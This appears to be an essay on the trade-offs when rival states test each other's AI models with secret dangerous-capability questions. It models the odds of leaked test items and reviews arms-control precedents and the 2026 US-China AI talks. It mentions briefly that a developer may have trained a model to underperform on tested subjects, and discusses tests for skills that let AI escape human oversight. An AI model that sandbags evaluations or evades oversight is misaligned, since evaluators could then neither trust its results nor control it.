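The chance that the model can help with the secret technique, which nobody tested for, is still 20%. The chance that it is dangerous in at least one of the two ways has fallen only from 36% to 22%, and almost all of the remaining risk comes from the secret technique.

A model that fails at textbook virology is unlikely to manage an unpublished method, so a clean result would be some evidence that it can't carry out the secret technique either. That inference depends on how well the testers elicit the model's abilities, since the developer may have trained it to do badly on the whole subject.

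Only the evaluating state knows which tests it left out. If it announces that a rival's model has passed, its allies may assume that the result covers every danger the state knows about, and the developer may advertise it that way. The state could correct them by saying that it had withheld its most sensitive tests, but this would reveal to the rival that such tests exist.

### Why the tested state might accept

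The tested state has its own calculation to make. Accepting the tests could reassure its rival and find dangers that its own scientists have missed. It might also get to read the questions. Against this, it risks exposing its model. Let *S* be the value of the reassurance and the outside check, *G* the value of reading the questions, *m* the chance of losing the model's secrets and *M* the loss if that happens. The tested state should accept if:

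*S* + *qG* > *mM*

If *S* is 3, *G* is 20, *m* is 5% and *M* is 100, the tested state should accept only if *q* is above 10%. The evaluating state will submit its secret item only if *q* is below 12.5%, so the two can agree only if *q* is between 10% and 12.5%. Protecting the questions well enough to bring *q* down to 10% or less would lose the tested state's consent. Protecting the model better is more promising, because if *m* fell to 2%, the tested state would accept even if it had no chance of reading anything.

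The two governments are also likely to disagree about *q*. The tested state's intelligence service knows whether it can break into the hardware, but the evaluating state has to guess, and should revise its guess once the rival accepts or refuses the tests. Suppose 10% of rivals can read the tests, and these rivals accept 90% of the time while the others accept 40% of the time. Of 1,000 rivals, 90 would accept and be able to read the tests, and 360 would accept without being able to, so one acceptance in five would come from a rival that can read them. An evaluating state that was ready to send its secret item when *q* was 10% should withdraw it once the rival accepts.

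A good test also reveals how capable the model is. When this is unwanted, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, call it "unintended capabilities disclosure". They were writing about track II talks, which are unofficial meetings between private citizens, in this case mainly American and Chinese AI experts. A rival that learned a country was strong in AI-assisted cyber defence might invest in better attacks or compete in another field. It might also act more boldly if it were less uncertain about the country's military strength.

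It is less clear whether disclosure makes the race to build powerful AI more dangerous. Guest and Williams cite two mathematical models with different results. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, more disclosure increases the danger. In a later model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, more disclosure does so only if a small lead greatly improves a competitor's chance of finishing first. Both models depend on strong assumptions, for example that each developer acts as a single rational decision-maker.

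Anthropic refused to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release, which shows that even a friendly evaluator may not get access. The White House had asked that American officials go first, reportedly so that they could secure their own systems, but the company may also have had its own reasons for refusing.

The reported reason for the refusal concerned what the model could do and who might have it, rather than the British questions. OpenAI let the institute test Astra, so the refusal doesn't show that American developers always turn foreign governments away. The refusal is also an imperfect guide to what a rival state would do, because a company has little use for a foreign government's secrets, while an intelligence service might value them highly.

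### Transparency, security and deterrence

Arms control poses a similar problem. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that the main obstacle is a trade-off between transparency and security. An agreement needs enough monitoring to show that a state is complying, but that monitoring may reveal weaknesses a rival could exploit. If no arrangement can show compliance without exposing too much, the states go on arming. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

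In their theory, transparency endangers the inspected state. A secret test also endangers the inspector, which makes an acceptable arrangement harder to find.

It can help if both states agree on the testing instruments. Under the Open Skies Treaty, members let each other fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) explain in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the aircraft could carry only certified sensors with a fixed resolution. The observed country could inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply its own. Two governments could likewise agree on the test software and how much detail the result should contain. But the test items would still show which subjects interest the tester, just as a flight path shows which places interest the observer.

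A state may want its rival to know what capabilities it has. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, study secret military capabilities that lose some of their value once an adversary knows about them. Revealing one can deter the adversary, but also helps it prepare a defence. Green and Long argue that a state is more likely to reveal a capability if it has others that could do the same job, or if the adversary would struggle to counter it.

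The submission rule can include this motive. Suppose the evaluating state would lose 40 by exposing a technique but gain 30 from the deterrent effect. Its net loss is then 10, and the limit on *q* rises from 12.5% to 50%. If the gain from deterrence were more than 40, the state would want the rival to read the item.

But deterrence better explains why a government would publish tests than why it would send an item in secret. A secret item deters the rival only if the rival reads it, and a government that wants its rival to know something can tell it directly. The rival must also believe the item, and it may think an alarming one is a decoy.

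The United States has helped a rival with safety technology when doing so revealed little. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. According to Bucknall and colleagues, both countries saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation (a large *B*), and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about weapons (a small *L*).

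### What experts think rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of AI safety in which rival states might cooperate. They asked whether cooperation in each would advance dangerous AI in general, help one rival more than the other, expose sensitive information or give someone an opportunity to do harm. They judged it less challenging to cooperate on verification and shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. The table gives some of their reasons.

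| Area | What could go wrong | What could reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Verification (checking claims about AI systems or data centres) | Inspectors might learn about a data centre's security, or a partner might build in a back door | Check only claims that all sides already know about, and develop the methods in public |
| Protocols (agreed procedures and standards) | States might promote standards that favour their own companies | Write down only what all sides already know |
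| Infrastructure (shared computers and software) | A partner might use shared computers to build dangerous systems | Share general testing software, which reveals little |
| Evaluations | Partners might have to reveal elicitation methods or knowledge of cyber offense | Test for less sensitive problems, such as false or biased answers |

Elicitation methods are a concern because they can also improve a model. Telling a model to "think step by step" made it do much better on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A state that shares its best methods for drawing out a dangerous skill may therefore help its rival produce that skill. A test that produces a numerical score can also help the rival, even if its questions contain no secrets, because a government trying to build a better cyberweapon can use the score to measure its progress.

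The ranking is a judgment by researchers, none of whom listed a Chinese institution. They did not measure how much any real exchange had revealed, and they say that rivals need not avoid evaluations altogether. The ranking also depends on how broadly one defines each area. For example, a jointly written test for biased answers would probably reveal less than letting foreign inspectors into a data centre.

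Guest and Williams's list of safer topics includes the lessons developers have learned from testing for dangerous capabilities and the rules that should govern such tests. They would share technical details for one kind of evaluation, which looks for skills that could help an AI system escape human oversight. The list does not include details of tests for weapons skills.

They selected these topics to avoid unintended disclosure of a country's AI capabilities and to avoid proliferation, by which they mean spreading knowledge of how to build more powerful dual-use or offensive AI. Neither danger covers what a test reveals about its author's fears and sources. A question about an unpublished poison might reveal nothing about the evaluating state's AI or how to build a better model, yet still expose a secret research programme. A government that used their list to decide what to discuss would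 need to check for this separately.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The American and Chinese governments have said far more about discussing AI than about testing it. According to Bucknall and colleagues, AI was first a topic at a meeting between the two presidents in 2023, and officials held dedicated talks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, the presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two countries could make this promise without showing each other a model or a test question, but it gave neither a way to check that the other was keeping it.

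The next dialogue began as part of trade negotiations. On 20 September 2026, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The proposal left out chip export controls, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Four days later, China's commerce ministry confirmed that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had held a first dialogue on AI (CCTV News, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*).

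Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to a regular dialogue, which the White House named the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese foreign ministry said the dialogue was for exchanging views on the risks and benefits of AI.

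An alert after an accident reveals different secrets than a test does. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company. By reporting this, the United States would reveal what its model can do and perhaps how it noticed the break-in, but not which weapons it fears. It would have a strong reason to report the accident, because China might otherwise mistake it for an attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche made a similar argument for a hotline, but the investor Stephen Wu said a hotline's value would depend on what counted as an incident and who was at each end.

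Chinese commentary before the November meeting also focused on incidents. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by an account linked to Chinese state television, suggested that the two countries start by agreeing on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if a government failed to report. The post also called for China to participate fully in wider discussions of AI and for more countries to have a say. It did not propose that either country test the other's models.

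Shared definitions would still help with testing. If the governments agreed on what counts as a serious loss of control, they could write tests for it together. These tests would probably draw less on secret weapons research than tests in biology or chemistry, so China's interest in loss of control fits well with the evaluations whose details Guest and Williams would share. But tests of whether a model can escape oversight may still involve hacking, and the governments might want to keep some of those methods secret.

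Yuyuan Tantian also reported that Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested California could move first and build trust while the federal government went more slowly. A state government has fewer national secrets to lose, so its *L* would be smaller, but it would also be less able to test for the dangers that only intelligence agencies know about.

On the American side, Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reported plans to share testing methods. Sharing methods is much safer than sharing test items if the governments stick to matters such as how many times to repeat a test, but the best elicitation methods would be as sensitive as some items. Kyle Chan of the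 Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thought that Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for him to approve talks, but that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, where Asia-Pacific leaders held a summit on 18 and 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Neither article mentions any exchange about testing.

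Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had planned a separate AI dialogue for 27 November. It is unclear whether the dialogue took place, and so whether officials exchanged the testing practices Bessent had mentioned.

Three days before the planned date, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If each government made its own developers run the agreed tests, neither would have to share secret test questions with the other, but each would have to trust the other's results or find a way to verify them.

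### How well the rule fits

Some past cases fit the submission rule. American nuclear specialists asked Claude their secret questions inside a classified system, where *q* was low. British and American testers ran only a few tests on Kimi K3 while they waited for its weights, which would soon let them run the rest on their own computers. The US-China talks have also favoured subjects that reveal little about either country's weapons research.

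But fear of exposing secrets can't be the whole explanation. If it were, the United States and China should have been willing to test each other's models with harmless questions, for which *L* is close to zero. The American and British institutes ran a joint test of OpenAI's o1 in 2024, but there is no public sign that the United States and China have tried even a simple version. Either they see little benefit in it or something else prevents it.

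Politics may be one obstacle. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which is a reason to keep Chinese officials away from the best American models. Chips are another obstacle. The United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, two days before the summit began. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the NVIDIA H200 chips it could still buy under licence and was trying to build its own. The less hardware the two countries have in common, the harder it will be to find an enclave that both trust.

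The rule is also difficult to disprove, because outsiders can't see the values a government gives to *B*, *q* and *L*, and almost any decision would fit some set of values. The rule would gain support if the two governments tested each other's models with jointly written questions but still held back their secret ones. If they kept refusing harmless tests that both admitted would be useful, something other than the rule would have to explain the refusals.

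China also has more to gain from a mutual exchange than the United States, because it can't download the leading American models, while American testers can run many Chinese models on their own servers. China's draft export rules could change this by keeping its best models closed. In the example, if testing a Chinese model on Chinese servers became worth 5 to the United States instead of 0.5, the risk it should accept for a secret item would rise from 1.25% to 12.5%.
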